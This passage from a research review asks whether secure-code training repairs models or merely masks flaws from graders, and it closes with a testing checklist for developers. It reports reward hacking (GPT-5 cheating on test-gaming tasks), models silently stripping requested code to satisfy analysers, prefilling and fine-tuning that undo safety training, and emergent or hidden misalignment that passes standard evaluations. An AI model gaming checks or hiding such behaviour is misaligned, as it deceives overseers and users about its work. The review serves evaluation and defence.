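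A fair test of transfer also needs to compare the model with its version from before the targeted training, because models without that training are inconsistent too. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol often avoided a vulnerability in one version of a task but not in the others. If a trained model writes secure code for one version and not another, it may have been just as inconsistent before the training.

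### Do other graders confirm it?

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, retested four methods on 2,341 Python tasks, running both functional tests and three static analysers on the same programs. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model, CodeGuard+ restricts the text the model can choose as it writes, and PromSec keeps rewriting the prompt until an analyser finds nothing wrong with the code.

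The analysers' results differed widely. CodeQL passed nearly every program, even those from models that used none of the four methods, while Bearer and Bandit passed about 25% fewer. The researchers found 21 vulnerable programs in a sample they inspected by hand. CodeQL missed 19 of them, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12. A language model, Llama 3.3, flagged all 21, but it also flagged every secure program in the sample.

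Most of the methods lowered the share of programs that passed both the functional tests and all three analysers. With PromSec, for example, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs that passed Bandit rose from 75% to 85% on one set of tasks. But the share that passed the functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed both the tests and all three analysers fell from 32% to 24%.

To find out why, Dai and colleagues examined cases in which DeepSeek-Coder had originally written a working but insecure program, and a method had turned it into one that passed the analysers but no longer worked. In most of these cases, the method had simply removed the risky code:

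| Method | Cases examined | Risky code removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

In one case, a program for creating files kept only its import lines and the first line of its function. However, SVEN also broke 59% of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had already been secure and working. Some of the lost functionality therefore came from general damage to the model's ability to program, rather than from a way of satisfying the analyser.

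The study used small models and older commercial ones. Some results were positive. CodeGuard+ raised the combined rate for CodeLlama and Mistral, although the researchers had given it information about which weaknesses the analysers found in the original model's code.

Kadam found a similar pattern with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The table compares an analyser's warnings with two benchmarks that run the code. The fair comparison is again with the untrained model's best of four attempts.

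| Method | Programs with a security warning | CWEval: working and secure | BaxBench: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45% | 49% | 33% |
| Best of four | 36% | 55% | 40% |
| Revising after analyser warnings | 15% | 56% | 38% |
| Imitation | 32% | 54% | 37% |
| Preference training | 28% | 55% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28% | 56% | 38% |

Revising the code after warnings more than halved the number of programs with a warning, but made no clear difference to scores on CWEval or BaxBench, which run the code. Reinforcement learning also reduced warnings without a clear gain on either benchmark. The margin of error is about seven points on CWEval and four on BaxBench, so these results can't rule out a small improvement. The warnings also came from a different set of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

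Kadam then compared 29 published security techniques with the best of about four attempts. A rule-based detector flagged less code as insecure for 23 of the techniques, but only 6 scored higher on CWEval. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the imbalance suggests that it is easier to reduce warnings than to write secure programs that work.

Static analysis leaves a lot of room for masking. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a check of GitHub Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of programs and people found it in 74%. If CodeQL raised no false alarms, it passed about three quarters of the vulnerable programs. Some researchers now check for missed weaknesses. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), for instance, supplements CodeQL with a second analyser and a manual inspection of 40 programs.

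### Security tests that a comment could pass

Tests can have blind spots too, especially if they don't run the program. Wu and colleagues took most of the vulnerabilities in the Last Secure Code Benchmark from an existing collection called CVE-Factory, which came with its own tests. Many of these tests searched the source text, which is why a comment could be enough to pass some of them. In the YAML import described earlier, a test that searched for the word `SafeConstructor` would accept this insecure code:

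```java
// Use SafeConstructor
new Yaml().load(text)
```

The replacement tests attack the running program instead. To check these tests, the researchers pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments. They required this version to fail the tests and the real fix to pass.

There is no evidence that any model exploited the original tests. But if a developer had used them as a reward, the comment would have received the same reward as the repair. Models do exploit weak tests. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect programs written only for the tested cases, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of its tasks.

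### Does it survive rewording?

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reworded the comments that tell a model what to write. One version turned instructions into a beginner's informal questions. Another reversed security advice, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". They first graded the code with CodeQL, as the methods' developers had.

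| Prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% |
| Informal question | about 85% | 86% |
| Reversed security advice | 81% | 81% |

The informal questions are the better test of masking. A model that disables input validation when told to is following an instruction, so the drop in the last row doesn't show that its training was superficial. SafeCoder lost only about three points with informal questions, which suggests that training repaired the quality, at least as CodeQL measures it. SVEN lost about nine, but the same model had scored 59% without SVEN's prefix in the original study, so most of the improvement probably survived the change in wording.

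Reversing the advice also made the prefix trained to produce insecure code less effective, raising the rate of secure code from 35% to 46%. Rewording seems to weaken a prefix whether it steers the model toward secure or insecure code, as we would expect if the prefix mainly selects between behaviors the model already has.

Tessa and colleagues also measured how often programs were both secure and working, using 67 tasks. The abstract says this rate collapsed to between 3% and 17% after rewording, but it was already low. By the strictest measure, it was 7% for SVEN, 10% for SafeCoder and 16% for PromSec with the original prompts, and 9%, 9% and 18% with reversed advice. However, the share of programs that passed the unit tests fell from 6% to 1% for SVEN and from 13% to 3% for PromSec. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, because programs had to pass the unit tests to meet the strictest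 measure. The experiment therefore shows that these methods rarely produced secure, working code, but not whether rewording made them worse.

Prompts can also change which weaknesses appear. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 424 security-sensitive tasks with increasing amounts of security guidance. For GPT-4o, severe findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while minor ones rose from 32% to 43.5%. Replacing severe weaknesses with minor ones is a benefit, so the result is better than the title suggests. Severe and minor findings have to be counted separately to show both changes.

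The stricter prompts also led the models to remove or rewrite risky operations that the user had explicitly requested, without telling the user. Urmi and colleagues judged security by static analysis, which would score such a change as an improvement even if the program no longer did what the user wanted. The study involved no training and used older models, but a training reward based on the same analysers would have the same flaw.

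### How deep does safety training go?

The best evidence on further training concerns a different quality, the refusal of harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response.

They showed how much those tokens matter by writing the start of the response themselves. The pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but to only 2% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started a safety-trained model's response with part of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully more than half the time.

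Ordinary training allows this shortcut. Human-written example responses rarely start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. A pretrained model tends to continue a response the way it began, so once training has changed the opening, it has little effect on later tokens.

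Safety training of this kind was easy to undo. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 76% after four updates and 88% after six. The test was severe because the new training directly opposed the old. The researchers also note that training on harmless data can weaken safety, which is a more realistic concern for developers who adapt a model to their own work.

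Targeted training can also change more than the opening words of a response. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between positions 20 and 100 of a response, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its method has the model assess a request before deciding how to respond. This spreads the effect of training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in the opening words.

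Models may already have the information a deeper repair needs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguished harmful text more clearly as a response went on. The distinction was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

None of this shows that training for secure code is equally shallow. A refusal usually depends on the opening words, while a security decision can come anywhere in a program. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Tessa and colleagues trained their models further after applying the security methods, so they could not test whether the improvement would last.

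### When training on insecure code changes everything else

Narrow training can also have effects far from its target. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them. Afterwards, the models gave malicious advice and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

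Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The vulnerable code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant apparently harming users without telling them.

The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in four large models, including the newer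 Qwen3.5.

Researchers disagree about what changes inside the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that identified internal features associated with a "misaligned persona", which predicted and controlled the behaviour. It also cites evidence that different kinds of harmful training lead to a similar internal change. Another explanation is that the new training wears away earlier safety training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations.

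The result shows that a model can connect how it writes code with how it behaves elsewhere, but not that it has a single internal representation of code security. The shared change seems to concern harmful behaviour in general, and the skill of writing insecure code is partly separate from it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's affected training runs, models had learned an average of 93% of that skill by the last checkpoint before the wider misbehaviour appeared.

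Betley and colleagues' result does not mean that an ordinary vulnerability is a sign of bad intentions. Their training examples were consistently insecure, whereas models usually write vulnerable code because people often do. There is also little reason to expect secure-code training to make a model better behaved in general, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that it slightly weakened alignment.

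### Good scores that conceal what a model has learned

Research on emergent misalignment has also produced the clearest evidence of masking. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models the usual questions, then repeated them with an instruction to write the answer inside a short Python template, which resembled the training data.

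| Insecure share of training data | GPT-4o: usual questions | GPT-4o: Python template | GPT-4.1: usual questions | GPT-4.1: Python template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22% | below 2.1% | 31% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25% | below 2.1% | 43% |

The figures are the share of misaligned answers. On the usual questions, the helpful conversations appeared to solve the problem almost completely, but the template showed that the models had learned to misbehave in a particular context.

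Training on good examples afterwards had a similar result. Models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard tests after further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. Training on the educational examples, which had seemed safe in the original experiment, also made GPT-4.1 misbehave when the test questions included cues from the training prompts.

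These interventions still often removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations and made it less common even in prompts with cues. Dubiński and colleagues also found less hidden misbehaviour when they trained a model on its own outputs or included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own outputs, so it may be less prone to this problem than imitation, but the experiments did not test that directly.

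### How to tell repair from masking

A developer could test a new training method as follows:

1. Try to fool the grader before training. It should reject an empty program, the original vulnerable code, and the vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments. It should accept several secure solutions written in different ways.
2. Compare the trained model with the original at the same number of attempts, and select among the attempts in the same way. Otherwise, extra attempts can look like an effect of training.
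3. Run functional and security tests on the same programs, and add an analyser that the training did not use. CWEval's 119 tasks are too few to detect an improvement of a few points reliably, so use a larger set as well.
4. Keep some types of weakness, projects and programming languages out of training, and report their results separately.
5. Reword each task in several ways that preserve its meaning. Include some prompts that closely resemble the training data and some that do not, and measure how much the original model's results change too.
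6. Train both models further on ordinary, unrelated data and test them again. Check some unrelated abilities as well, because further training can erase real skills too.
7. Have security experts inspect a random sample of the programs that the grader passed, before and after training.

The last check measures masking most directly. In the invented example at the start of this section, 31% of the programs that grader A passed before training were broken or insecure. That figure would fall to 11% after repair and rise to 49% after masking. Grader A gives both outcomes the same score, but inspecting 100 passing programs from each model would be enough to reveal a difference that large.
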